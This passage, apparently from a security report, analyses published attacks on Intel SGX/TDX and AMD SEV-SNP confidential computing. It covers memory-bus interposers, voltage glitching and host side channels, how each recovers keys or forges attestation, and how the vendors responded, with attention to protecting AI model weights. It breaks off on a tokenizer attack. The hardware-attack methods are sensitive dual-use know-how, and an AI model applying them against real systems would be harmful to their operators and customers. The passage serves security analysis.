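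The attacker needs control of the host as well as access to the hardware. The setup can monitor only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight modules, or sixteen channels, to enable SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore used their control of the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel and to make the processor send it to memory instead of keeping it in its caches. A technician who attached the device without controlling the host's software would see far less.

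Their main target was the key behind Intel's attestation. SGX and TDX both depend on a small Intel-signed enclave that certifies the keys used to sign reports. When that enclave signs something, it uses its permanent private key, *d*, together with a fresh secret number, *k*. The signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and anyone can compute a fingerprint, *h*, of the signed message. These satisfy

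*s = (h + r·d) / k*

where all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. Someone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and compute the permanent key:

*d = (s·k − h) / r*

The enclave's code processes *k* in short groups of digits and uses each group to select an entry from a table, as in the example above. The researchers built a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, watched which entry the code selected at each step, and recovered *k* from a single signing operation.

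The researchers attacked a machine that had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. With the machine's attestation key, they could sign reports describing protected SGX or TDX machines that did not exist. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the workload without any TEE.

The researchers also showed that better protection for Intel's attestation enclave would not solve the problem. They attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose participants keep a shared master key inside SGX enclaves. They read a private key directly from the network's own enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without using their forged reports, which would also have let them join the network and receive it.

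On AMD hardware, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM. In remarks quoted by The Hacker News, they stressed that the relevant OpenSSL code is fully constant-time and that ciphertext hiding was on. They recommended software changes to stop ciphertexts from repeating, but expected these to be expensive. Nobody has found evidence of criminals using the attack.

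Model weights are hard to guess, but standard code handles a cryptographic key in small pieces, one at a time, and each piece is easier to guess. An attacker who gets the right key doesn't need to read the weights off the bus.

### Does AMD's exclusion cover a device that only listens?

In bulletin AMD-SB-3040, AMD declined to mitigate TEE.fail and called "physical vector attacks" out of scope under Table 1 of its white paper.

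The table doesn't contain that general rule. The only row on physical access that it excludes is "Active DRAM corruption", and TEE.fail corrupts nothing.

Excluding attacks that alter traffic on a memory bus does not exclude attacks that only read it. AMD could reply that anyone able to alter the traffic can also read it, but reading takes less ability, so a product that fails against an attacker who can tamper might still hold against one who can only eavesdrop. Encryption exists largely to prevent eavesdropping, so a reader of the white paper had grounds to expect that it would.

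A better defence of AMD is that its white paper excluded active corruption because it requires local access and resources, and a passive interposer requires them too. Even so, in the bulletin AMD interprets the table more broadly than it was written. AMD could have avoided the problem by citing its broader slides from 2021 or by adding a row to the table.

The table fits Battering RAM much better, because an interposer that redirects addresses while a VM is running actively corrupts memory, even though AMD's bulletin calls it aliasing. AMD had therefore written down a clear basis for its first refusal in 2025 but a doubtful one for its second.

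### What Intel's answers leave out

Intel's statement of 27 October 2025 covered WireTap, Battering RAM and a report from the company Fortanix about a potential attack using an interposer that can replay old data. Intel wrote that AES-XTS offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, and that it would therefore not issue a CVE number. It cited the 2021 paper on SGX by Johnson and colleagues.

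Intel responded to TEE.fail the next day, stating that the research didn't change its earlier position. It listed the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. But the announcement doesn't mention TDX, although the researchers had extracted a key that undermines TDX attestation. The earlier statement concerns attacks on SGX, so a TDX customer who followed Intel's references would have found no document excluding this attack on TDX until Intel published its table of protections the next month.

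Intel's one technical suggestion was to use cryptographic integrity on the fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as additional protection against Battering RAM. But in its response to TEE.fail, Intel described Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4 memory. Customers whose servers were vulnerable to the published attack would therefore have had to replace them to follow the advice.

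Intel also told customers to check how well the machines they rely on are guarded. A server's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying the certificates it holds, and a customer can consider this during attestation. This is useful if the customer trusts the owner's building and staff, which means trusting the owner with physical access.

The missing CVE numbers also affect comparisons between vendors, because people count them. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust*, which compares hardware vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, reports that AMD disclosed ten externally discovered ones affecting its newest platforms. Intel adds that researchers have broken foundational guarantees, including the isolation of confidential computing, on other platforms, but that nobody outside Intel has found such a problem on Intel's latest ones. TEE.fail falls within that period, and Intel itself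 lists the Xeon 6 as affected. The two statements are compatible only if an attack that Intel calls out of scope doesn't count as a problem. By giving BadRAM a CVE number, AMD may have made its products look worse in such a comparison than if it had refused.

### DDRop and the missing freshness

TEE.fail could read DDR5 memory but not change it. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses, and DDR5's redesigned command bus makes this impractical. In September 2026 a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published an attack that changes what the processor reads without redirecting addresses.

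De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, describe an interposer that drops selected memory writes. It introduces an error into a write command, so the memory module discards the command, and it blocks the signal that would have reported the error to the processor. For example, if the processor lowers a user's remaining password guesses from 3 to 2, the interposer can drop that write. The processor later reads the old value of 3, which decrypts correctly.

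The parts for each interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory bus, which made them easier to notice. This one runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, but the vendors already assume an attacker can do that. Once the interposer is installed, the attacker can do everything else through software.

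The researchers report that DDRop works against server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Their most detailed results concern TDX. A TDX virtual machine (VM) has tables that translate its addresses into physical locations. Trusted Intel software, the TDX module, manages these tables and keeps them in memory, encrypted with the VM's own key. When the module sets up a new table, it first writes empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps contents that the attacker prepared in advance, which decrypt into usable entries. The attacker does this to their own VM, which can then reach any physical address in the machine. The researchers report that this step works every time.

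What the attacker can do next depends on the TDX integrity mode:

| Result | Logical integrity (the default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's VM | Yes | Not shown |
| Switch another customer's VM into debug mode | Yes | Blocked by the tag |
| Make the attacker's own VM report a false measurement | Yes | Yes |

Under logical integrity, the attacker can overwrite the control data of someone else's VM. Because that VM uses a different key, the overwritten data decrypts to random bits. One of those bits controls debug mode, so each attempt has a 50 percent chance of switching debug mode on. At least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. The host can then use Intel's debugging functions to copy the VM's memory unencrypted and restore the original ciphertext. The victim VM continues with its attestation status unchanged.

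Cryptographic integrity stops this because the tag depends on the key, so data written under the attacker's key fails the check in the victim's VM. It doesn't stop attackers from changing their own VM, where the keys match and the old entries still carry valid tags. A VM's launch measurement is a fingerprint of the software it started with. The researchers started their own VM and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate VM. The TDX module then signed a report containing the false measurement.

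The last result in the table matters for model weights because a key server would receive a valid report from a genuine, fully updated processor, showing the approved software and no debugging. The server would then send the weights' key to the attacker's VM. Cryptographic integrity can protect weights that are already inside an honest VM, but it can't protect a key that the server later sends to a machine with this interposer.

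A signing key stolen with TEE.fail works from any computer, whereas DDRop requires the tampered machine to sign each false report. A model owner can therefore keep out most DDRop attackers by accepting only certain machines, provided the owner has good reason to trust the people around those machines.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than read its data. The researchers told Intel and AMD about it before publishing. The exclusions both companies had already published fit DDRop more closely than TEE.fail. DDRop drops writes on a running machine, which is a form of active corruption, and AMD excludes active corruption. Intel's table lists "No" for protection against physical replay in both modes. Intel had also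 placed Fortanix's replay attack out of scope eleven months earlier.

Even so, few customers would have foreseen the result from Intel's table. In its footnote on cryptographic integrity, Intel promises only enhanced protection against attacks between VMs "that do not involve replay". A careful reader could infer that an attacker might put old data back in memory, but would need to know much more about TDX to see that old data in an address table lets a rogue VM pass attestation.

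### What a fix in silicon would require

Neither company can add the missing protection to chips already in use. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, according to Chuang and colleagues. The Hacker News reports that fixing Battering RAM would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

A new chip would have to add several things, since the attacks exploit different gaps:

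| Attack | What the attacker does | Cost | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Makes a module overstate its size | $10 | An alias check at startup |
| Battering RAM | Redirects addresses after startup | $50 | Tags and freshness |
| WireTap, TEE.fail | Records repeated ciphertext | Up to about $1,000 | Ciphertext that changes with every write |
| DDRop | Discards writes | $159 | Freshness |

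To make the ciphertext change with each write, the processor must store a version number for each block of memory. Keeping these numbers in ordinary memory would be enough against a device that only reads the bus. Guaranteeing freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest data and not an old copy, also requires a record that never leaves the chip, like the top of the counter tree in the first SGX processors.

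Such a tree would add a lot of overhead at server scale. In Gueron's design, each level is an eighth the size of the one below, and a top level of 4 kilobytes inside the processor can cover 128 megabytes of data. Intel's limit for server SGX on one processor is 512 gigabytes, which is 4,096 times as much. Since 4,096 is 8 to the fourth power, the tree would need four more levels. In the worst case, reading one block would take ten fetches from memory instead of six. The counters would occupy about 73 gigabytes, not including space for tags. A cache would avoid many of the extra fetches, and a newer design could pack the counters more tightly, but these figures show why Intel's engineers gave up the tree when customers asked for more memory.

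Another approach is to protect the connection between the processor and the memory module instead of the stored data. The two would share a key and number their messages, so a recording would show no repeats and a missing write would put their counts out of step. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the DDR interface to make secure memory cheaper. Intel already applies the same principle to the link between its processors, which it encrypts and protects against replay. But the memory module would need its own security circuits and a way to prove that it is genuine, which Intel and AMD can't provide without the memory manufacturers.

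Chip designers could also move the memory into the processor package, where there are no exposed wires to tap. That makes an interposer far harder to attach, but it limits how much memory fits, and the owner can't add more later.

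## How did the vendors answer voltage glitching?

Encrypted memory doesn't protect a program if the processor miscalculates. An attacker can cause errors by lowering the processor's supply voltage for a few millionths of a second, which is called voltage glitching. Some of these errors reveal a key or let forged firmware pass a check. Since 2019, researchers have used voltage glitching against SGX and SEV, sometimes from software and sometimes with a cheap device attached to the motherboard. Intel fixed the software attacks but declined to fix the hardware ones. AMD's responses don't follow as clear a pattern.

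### How a voltage drop causes a wrong answer

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. In each step, electrical signals pass through a series of transistors and have to reach the end before the next tick, when the chip stores whatever value is there. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage. If the voltage drops too far, some signals arrive late and the chip stores a wrong bit. If it drops further, the machine crashes.

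*Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues) could corrupt multiplications but not additions, probably because longer chains of transistors fail first as voltage drops. In *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020), three Intel machines multiplied 11,403,264 by 24 at reduced voltage. All three produced 206,569,472 instead of the correct answer, 273,678,336.

One such error can reveal a cryptographic key. RSA, a common signature method, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. To save time, many programs calculate a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and then combine them. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so the public number is 33, and the correct signature on a message is 29. If a glitch spoils the half for 3, the program might output 7 instead. The half for 11 is still right, so the two signatures differ by a multiple of 11, in this case 22.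 The largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, one of the secret primes. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but a computer can still find the common divisor almost instantly.

A glitch can also make a processor skip an instruction or execute it incorrectly. If that instruction was supposed to reject a bad signature, the program continues as though the signature were valid.

### Plundervolt, which Intel fixed

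Processors constantly adjust their own voltage to save power. Intel's Core processors also had an undocumented control that let privileged software adjust it. Murdock and colleagues used this control to lower the voltage while an SGX enclave was running. They recovered RSA and AES keys from enclaves and made bug-free enclave code use memory outside the enclave. SGX's memory engine didn't help, because the low voltage caused errors inside the processor, which then encrypted the wrong results and gave them valid tags.

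The attacker needed control of the host's software but no physical access. Intel had designed SGX to withstand exactly that attacker, and it treated the attack as a vulnerability. The researchers reported it in June 2019. In December, Intel (2019) published an advisory for CVE-2019-11157 and rated the severity "high". The same CVE covers two similar attacks by other teams, including *V0LTpwn* (2019). According to Dark Reading's *Intel Issues Fix for 'Plundervolt' SGX Flaw*, the problem affected five generations of Core processors and several lines of Xeon.

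Intel issued a BIOS update that locked the voltage control at startup and a microcode update that made attestation show whether the lock was on. The BIOS update alone would have achieved little, because SGX is meant to protect against a hostile host, which could leave the update out. Even a cooperative host might lack the lock. Chen and colleagues installed the newest BIOS on their three test machines, and two still allowed software to lower the voltage. For a machine without the lock, Intel's attestation service returns the status "configuration needed", and a key server can then refuse to send its secrets.

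The processor also derives different attestation keys depending on whether the control is locked, so an unlocked machine can't pass for a locked one. Threatpost reported that Intel planned to change the keys in early 2020.

Murdock and colleagues had recommended locking the control, but they thought the fix was ad hoc because other power-management features might allow the same attack. They also noticed that the processor requests its voltage from a separate chip over an unauthenticated connection, so someone with physical access might send requests to that chip directly. They thought SGX's threat model included such a person.

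### VoltPillager, which Intel did not fix

The team that tested this included three of the Plundervolt researchers. Their device, VoltPillager, is a small circuit board that costs about $30. It attaches to the connection between the processor and the voltage regulator, the chip that supplies the processor's power. VoltPillager sends its own voltage requests over this connection, and the regulator carries them out because it can't distinguish them from the processor's.

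VoltPillager extracted an RSA key from an enclave on a machine where the software control was locked. Chen and colleagues also attacked an unmodified sample program from Microsoft's Open Enclave toolkit. On one machine they got a usable error within 15 seconds and calculated the program's AES key from it in about two minutes. They discovered a new kind of error, in which the processor briefly keeps using a number's old value after changing it. In a test program, this error defeated a length check and let the program write past its limit.

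The researchers reported the attack to Intel in March 2020. In May, Intel replied that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was out of scope for SGX, and that the Plundervolt patches "were not designed to protect against hardware-based attacks". According to the *VoltPillager* website, Intel assigned no CVE number.

Plundervolt and VoltPillager cause the same errors and expose the same keys. Intel fixed only Plundervolt because it reaches the voltage regulator through software, whereas VoltPillager requires physical access to the machine.

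The hardware attack is also much harder to fix. Adding authentication to the connection would not be enough, since an attacker could replace the regulator, and a dishonest cloud company could order motherboards with a glitching circuit built in. The processor could monitor its own voltage, as some smartcard chips do, but Intel's existing measurements, taken about a thousand times a second, could miss glitches, which can last 20 millionths of a second. Chen and colleagues concluded that the hardware would have to change. They suggested that, in the meantime, enclave developers run sensitive calculations twice and compare the results.

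Intel's phrase about opening the case also leaves some attacks unclassified. Many servers have a management chip that lets administrators control the machine remotely, and that chip may be able to adjust the processor's voltage. Chen and Oswald attacked SGX this way on Supermicro servers in *PMFault* (2023). Such an attacker neither uses the control that Intel locked nor opens the case. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) notes that the method can also destroy the processor.

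### One Glitch to Rule Them All

To glitch an enclave, an attacker must disrupt the right calculation while keeping the rest of the machine running. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked an easier target, the security processor inside AMD's chips.

When a server starts, the security processor first runs a program from read-only memory (ROM). This program loads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the motherboard and compares the key's fingerprint with one stored in the ROM. If they match, it uses the key to check the signatures on the firmware that runs next. The researchers lowered the voltage during the fingerprint check. When the glitch worked, the ROM program accepted their public key in place of AMD's, so it also accepted any firmware they had signed.

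The attack worked on all the generations that supported SEV at the time, Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. The equipment cost about $42. Nearly every attempt failed, but the device restarted the chip and tried again about 1,100 times an hour. Once the researchers had tuned the settings, it took on average 13.5 minutes to succeed on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

AMD could not patch these chips because the factory fixes the contents of the ROM permanently. Firmware updates replace only the programs that run after the ROM program has decided whether to trust them. The ROM program's instructions were correct, but the processor carried them out wrongly when the voltage was glitched. In future chips, AMD could add voltage sensors or make the ROM program repeat its checks.

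Attackers who run their own firmware on the security processor can read a VM's memory. SEV has debugging commands that decrypt this memory, and the firmware normally blocks them unless the VM's owner has allowed debugging. On a Zen 2 machine, Buhren and Krachenfels altered the newest available firmware so that the commands worked whatever the owner had chosen. Changing the firmware doesn't change the VM's measurement, so the machine would still pass attestation.

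They also extracted the secrets from which each chip derives its signing keys. AMD had designed SEV-SNP to limit the harm from a stolen signing key by tying each key to a firmware version, numbered from 0 to 255. The chip hashes a root secret 255 minus *v* times to get the secret for version *v*, so version 4's secret takes 251 hashes and version 3's takes 252. Someone who has version 4's secret can hash it once to get version 3's, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 4's from version 3's. If attackers break version 3, AMD can release version 4 and customers can stop accepting signatures from version 3.

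The researchers got around this by labelling their own firmware as version 255. The chip then gave that firmware the secret without hashing it. With the secret, they could calculate the signing keys for every version, including ones AMD had not yet released, so no update can shut out an attacker who has it.

### Using one chip's keys against another machine

AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. According to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, AMD said the attack had little real-world significance because it required physical access to a server.

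Buhren answered that the attacker needs physical access to an Epyc processor, but not necessarily the one running the victim's VM. A malicious administrator "could buy the CPU somewhere and use the extracted keys" in the data centre without tampering with any machine there.

AMD's reply doesn't address a thief who buys a Zen 3 processor, extracts its root secret at home and uses it to forge the reports that a key server relies on. Guards at the data centre can't prevent this, because nothing happens there that they could notice.

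For versions of SEV before SEV-SNP, the stolen key must come from the same generation of processor as the target, and the attacker may also need the cloud company to sign the key. AMD uses a different root key for each generation, so a key server that accepts only later generations will reject a report forged with a Zen 3 key.

A key server could also accept only particular chips. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes a proposal from Atul Payapilly, whose company had planned to use SEV. The cloud company would list the keys of all the processors it owns and check the chip against that list whenever a customer requested attestation. Buhren confirmed that this would stop someone from using a processor bought elsewhere. But customers would have to trust the cloud company to keep the list and check chips honestly, and an insider could still glitch a processor on the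 list. In March 2022, AMD declined to comment on the proposal or on the remote use of stolen keys.

### An excluded attack that AMD fixed

In Bulletin 3033, AMD treated a physical attack on its security processor as out of scope but released mitigations as defence in depth. AMD doesn't name the technique, so it may not have been glitching, but the consequence resembles that of the 2021 attack.

AMD released the update for its newest listed server processors, the 9005 series, on 10 November 2025, and began releasing it for the 7003, 8004 and 9004 series on 2 December. It did not explain what the update was for until August 2026, about eight to nine months later.

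AMD also made the fix visible through one bit in the attestation report. For the 7003 series (Zen 3), AMD notes that the update doesn't change the bootloader's version number, so a key server must also check the bit to tell whether a machine has the fix. The chip signs the report, so someone who had already stolen the chip's root secret could sign one with the bit set to any value.

### The same secret, taken by software

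In May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from a Zen 3 server processor without touching the hardware (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). This attack was separate from the flaw in bulletin 3033, which Shen had also reported.

The attacker must control the host and be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which software can do through the server's management chip. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attacker.

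The attack has two stages. The attacker first installs old firmware that still carries a valid AMD signature and exploits a flaw in how the ROM program decrypts it. AMD had disclosed that flaw in 2021 and responded by raising the version number, so that code running on the old firmware could get only the old version's keys. The second stage defeats that defence by recovering the root secret, which is stored in fuses, tiny parts of the chip that permanently record bits when a current burns them. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses after startup but not from burning more of them, and Shen and Qin found two ways to use this to recover the secret.

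AMD acknowledged the first stage and published a security brief about it. On the second stage, it told the researchers that an internal expert didn't believe "any action is necessary on this ticket", because that stage depended on the first, which exploited a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

That is a weak reason for doing nothing, because an attacker can always complete the first stage on Zen 3 server processors. The flaw behind that stage is in the ROM, and these processors can't block the old firmware. AMD may have had no useful fix to release, since an attacker could replace any new firmware with the old version. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that prevents the first stage.

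### What determined the answers

The severity of an attack doesn't explain how the vendors responded:

| Attack | How the attacker gets in | What the attacker gets | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt | Host software | Keys inside an enclave | Accepted and fixed |
| VoltPillager | Device on the motherboard | Keys inside an enclave | Out of scope, no fix |
| One Glitch | Device on the motherboard of any suitable server | VM memory and the root secret | Little real-world significance |
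| Bulletin 3033 | Physical access | Control of the security processor | Out of scope, but fixed |
| Shen and Qin | Host software | The root secret | No action on the second stage |

Intel's two responses differed according to whether the attacker needed physical access. AMD also used physical access to decide what was in scope, but that didn't determine what it fixed. It released updates for an attack it had excluded and took no action on part of an attack that needed only software. A model owner therefore can't tell whether an update exists from whether the vendor considers the attack in scope.

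### Did these answers narrow earlier promises?

Intel's answer to VoltPillager narrowed a claim it had made to customers. Vumetric's *Intel's SGX cloud-server security defeated by $30 chip, electrical shenanigans* (2020), a repost of an article from The Register, quotes Intel's description of SGX machines in Microsoft's cloud. Intel had said that even data-centre operators "with physical access to the servers cannot access the Intel SGX-protected data", but an operator could use VoltPillager to access that data.

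It is less clear whether Intel also narrowed its technical threat model. In his 2016 paper on the first SGX memory engine, Gueron assumed an attacker who tampers with the memory modules, which usually means opening the case. Read literally, Intel's reply excludes attacks that the engine was built to stop. But Gueron trusted everything inside the processor, which is where a voltage glitch causes errors, so Intel could have excluded glitching without contradicting him if it had worded its reply more carefully.

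AMD had made a similar promise in 2016, writing in a passage quoted by Buhren and Krachenfels that a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre "would not be able to access the data in a hosted VM". That was already hard to reconcile with AMD's description of the first SEV as protection from a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor. AMD's 2020 threat table has no row for voltage attacks, but its 2021 slides exclude attacks on voltage buses "while system is running".

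AMD can fairly cite the slides to a customer whose own server was glitched, but they don't adequately answer a customer who receives a forged report from a chip that a thief bought, because that customer's server was never under physical attack. AMD also explicitly promised that SEV-SNP would protect against firmware rollback, and Shen and Qin broke that protection on Zen 3 with software alone.

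## Why are side channels left to software developers?

A confidential VM runs on the host's machine, so the host can observe which parts of memory the VM uses and when. If that pattern depends on a secret, the host may be able to work out the secret without reading the VM's unencrypted memory or making the processor miscalculate. Intel and AMD exclude most of these side channels from what they promise, and they tell software developers to write programs whose behaviour doesn't reveal secrets. Cryptographers have written code like that for years, but most other software, including the software around an AI model, isn't written that way.

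### What the host can observe

Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, built a toolkit that records four side channels on AMD servers.

The host can use page tables to track which memory a VM uses, because it controls which 4,096-byte pages are available. If the host marks a page as absent, the VM stops when it next needs that page, and the processor reports the page to the host. The host then makes that page available, marks the previous one as absent and lets the VM continue. By repeating this, the host gets an ordered list of the pages the VM used.

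The host can get finer detail from the processor's caches, which it shares with the VM and which keep recently used data in 64-byte blocks. With PRIME+PROBE, the method AMD described in its 2020 white paper, the host can tell which block within a page the VM touched. Performance counters let it learn about the path the program took, such as how many branches it executed. On AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, the host can also read the VM's encrypted memory and see which 16-byte pieces have changed.

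| Side channel | What the host learns | AMD's remedy in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Page tables | Which 4,096-byte pages the VM uses, in order | None |
| Caches | Which 64-byte blocks the VM uses | None |
| Performance counters | How many branches and other events occurred | Counter virtualisation on Zen 5 |
| Visible ciphertext | Which 16-byte pieces changed, and whether an old value returned | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 |

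Intel's TDX gives the host less access than AMD does. The host can't read a VM's ciphertext, and only the trusted TDX module can edit the VM's page tables. But *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) still traced which pages and cache blocks a VM used. The TDX module lets the host temporarily block a range of pages, which the host needs to do when it moves a VM to another machine, and a VM that touches a blocked page stops, as it would on AMD. To trace cache blocks, the researchers timed the host's reads of the VM's private memory. The host receives a fixed pattern instead of data, but the read takes longer if the VM has recently used that block, and longer still if the VM has written to it.

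### Why the host sees more than a neighbour

Side-channel research on cloud computers often assumes that the attacker rents one VM and spies on another on the same server. That attacker has to pick out the victim's activity from everything else the machine is doing. An attacker who controls the host can remove most of that noise.

Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a feature for reserving cache space to make their measurements clearer. It increased the timing difference between cached and uncached blocks from about 40 processor cycles to more than 700.

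The host can also interrupt the VM after every instruction, a technique called single-stepping. Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2023) showed in *SEV-Step* that this works reliably on SEV-SNP, and used it to attack Linux's disk encryption. They said the attack succeeded partly because the encryption's developers had designed it for a weaker attacker than a malicious host.

Single-stepping is slow, and the host often doesn't need it. One test program in *SNPeek* normally finished in 0.46 milliseconds. It took 0.56 seconds when the host traced its pages and 8.67 seconds when the host also single-stepped it. Zhang and colleagues left single-stepping out of their evaluation and still found leaks in all three kinds of software they tested.

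A host can also run the same software on its own server with invented data, record what it can observe from outside the VM for each input, and train a classifier to recognise the patterns. The host then needs to record the real VM only once.

### What constant-time code looks like

AMD recommends "constant-time algorithms, and avoiding secret-dependent data accesses where appropriate". *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) defines constant-time code more strictly, requiring that neither the path a program takes nor its memory accesses depend on secret data.

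Suppose a program has a table containing the numbers 5, 9, 12 and 7, each in a different cache block, and it must look up the entry at a secret position between 0 and 3. The ordinary way is one line:

```
answer = table[secret]
```

If the secret is 2, the program touches only the block that holds 12, and a host watching the cache learns the secret. A constant-time version reads the whole table:

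```
answer = 0
for i = 0, 1, 2, 3:
    mask = 1 if i equals secret, otherwise 0
    answer = answer + mask × table[i]
```

The program now calculates 0×5 + 0×9 + 1×12 + 0×7, which is 12. It reads the same four blocks in the same order whatever the secret is. The programmer also has to calculate the mask with arithmetic rather than with an "if" that jumps to different instructions, because the host could detect the jump.

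The rewritten lookup does four times as many reads, which hardly matters for a table of four entries but would matter a great deal for a table of a million.

Cryptographic code suits this treatment because it is short, its tables are small and everyone agrees on what the secret is. Hornetz and colleagues tested their tools on an old version of the AES cipher in the OpenSSL library. They recovered information about the first byte of the key in 89 milliseconds and succeeded every time. But OpenSSL disables that version by default because it leaks this way, so the attack doesn't work on programs that use the default settings.

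### When constant-time code leaked anyway

In 2021, *CipherLeaks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) broke constant-time cryptography on AMD's SEV. The developers had followed the standard advice, which did not cover hosts that could read the ciphertext. A follow-up paper in 2022 examined the problem on SEV-SNP more systematically.

In May 2022, AMD (2022) published guidance for developers on how to limit these leaks. Its main example is a digital signature algorithm that works through a secret key one binary digit at a time. The program swaps two numbers in memory if the digit is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. A constant-time version reads and writes both numbers either way, so the timing and the memory addresses don't depend on the digit. But when the digit is 0, the program writes back the values that were already there, so the ciphertext stays the same. With a key that begins 1011, the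 host would see the ciphertext change, stay the same, change and change again.

AMD suggested writing the result to a new address each time, so the host sees new ciphertext whether or not the numbers were swapped.

The guidance contains three other techniques. A developer can store a random number or a counter beside a small secret, so that the 16-byte piece containing both never repeats. The program can combine a larger block of data with a fresh random value before each write. Developers should also avoid splitting a secret across two pieces. If one piece holds only the first byte of an 8-byte secret and the rest of that piece never changes, it has only 256 possible ciphertexts, which the host can learn to recognise.

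AMD presented its workarounds as generic ideas that "may or may not be useful in specific situations". Zhang and colleagues comment that these workarounds make constant-time programming even harder.

AMD handled one part of the problem itself. When a VM pauses, the processor saves its registers to memory, where the host could compare the ciphertext from one pause to the next. SEV-SNP can scramble the saved registers with a value that changes at every pause.

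AMD later went further with Zen 5, adding ciphertext hiding and counter virtualisation, which stops the host from reading a VM's performance counters. In its bulletin on *SNPeek*, AMD names both features as defences against leaks that it also classes as out of scope. An exclusion can therefore be temporary, since a vendor may decide to stop an attack in its next chip even though it owes owners of the current one no fix.

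New hardware doesn't help until the operator's software supports it. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, supported neither feature. Ciphertext hiding is also optional (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026), so a customer with a Zen 5 server can't assume it is on.

### AMD's three bulletins of 2026

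In 2026, AMD gave nearly the same answer to three pieces of research.

In bulletin 3043, published on 23 February, AMD wrote that all the techniques in *SNPeek* were "already known, documented, and out of scope". Most of that is fair, since Zhang and colleagues did not claim to have discovered page-table or cache attacks. They wanted to measure how much these attacks reveal about ordinary software, and the bulletin doesn't discuss their measurements.

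AMD then published bulletins 3035 and 3044 on 12 May. Bulletin 3035 covers quality-of-service features, which cloud companies need to stop one customer from slowing down the others. Researchers from Graz, CISPA and Fraunhofer had used these features to spy on a VM.

Bulletin 3044 concerns *TDXRay*, an attack on Intel's processors. The researchers sent their paper to AMD so that the company could check its own products. AMD replied that the paper revealed no new vulnerabilities in those products and again said the techniques were out of scope.

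All three bulletins recommend constant-time algorithms in the same words, and none lists a CVE number or a firmware update. A key server therefore has no new firmware version to require. Attestation can't show whether the software inside the VM follows the advice, so the model owner has to find out some other way.

### What Intel fixed after TDXdown

Intel built a defence against single-stepping into TDX. Each time something interrupts a VM, the TDX module checks how far the program has advanced and how much time has passed. If both figures are suspiciously small, the module runs the VM for another 1 to 32 instructions, a number chosen at random, before returning control to the host.

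Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth found two ways around this defence. In the first, the host slowed the processor down so that a single instruction seemed to take a normal amount of time and the defence never started. The second, StumbleStepping, let the defence start. While the module ran those extra instructions, it left traces in the cache that revealed how many the VM had executed. An instruction count can be enough to show which of two paths a program took.

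The researchers reported both attacks in October 2023. Intel reproduced them, issued CVE-2024-27457 and prepared a new version of the TDX module to stop the single-stepping, which its detector had failed to prevent. It declined to change the module to prevent instruction counting, although its own countermeasure had created that leak. Instead, it left developers to deal with the leak and referred them to its guidance on secure software.

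The fix for single-stepping held for about a year. In 2025, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues confirmed in *TDXploit* that the updated module stopped all known single-stepping attacks, then revived them with an accuracy above 99.99 percent. They used their own VM to work out the internal state of the random number generator, which let them predict how many instructions the defence would run. According to Hornetz and colleagues, each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, slow enough for a VM with a time limit to detect, and Intel has announced plans to fix this weakness too.

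Intel holds the developers of cryptographic libraries responsible for side-channel leaks in their code, but those developers do not all treat the leaks as vulnerabilities. Wilke and colleagues used StumbleStepping to recover a signing key from the library wolfSSL through a leak so small that earlier researchers had considered it unexploitable. WolfSSL fixed the code and assigned a CVE number. OpenSSL had a similar leak and began work on a fix, but as a policy it does not assign CVE numbers to side channels that require the attacker to be on the same physical machine. That policy makes sense for a program on its owner's server, but in a confidential VM the attacker is always on the same machine.

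### How a tokenizer gives away a prompt

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Hornetz and colleagues attacked this step in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, while it ran inside a TDX virtual machine.

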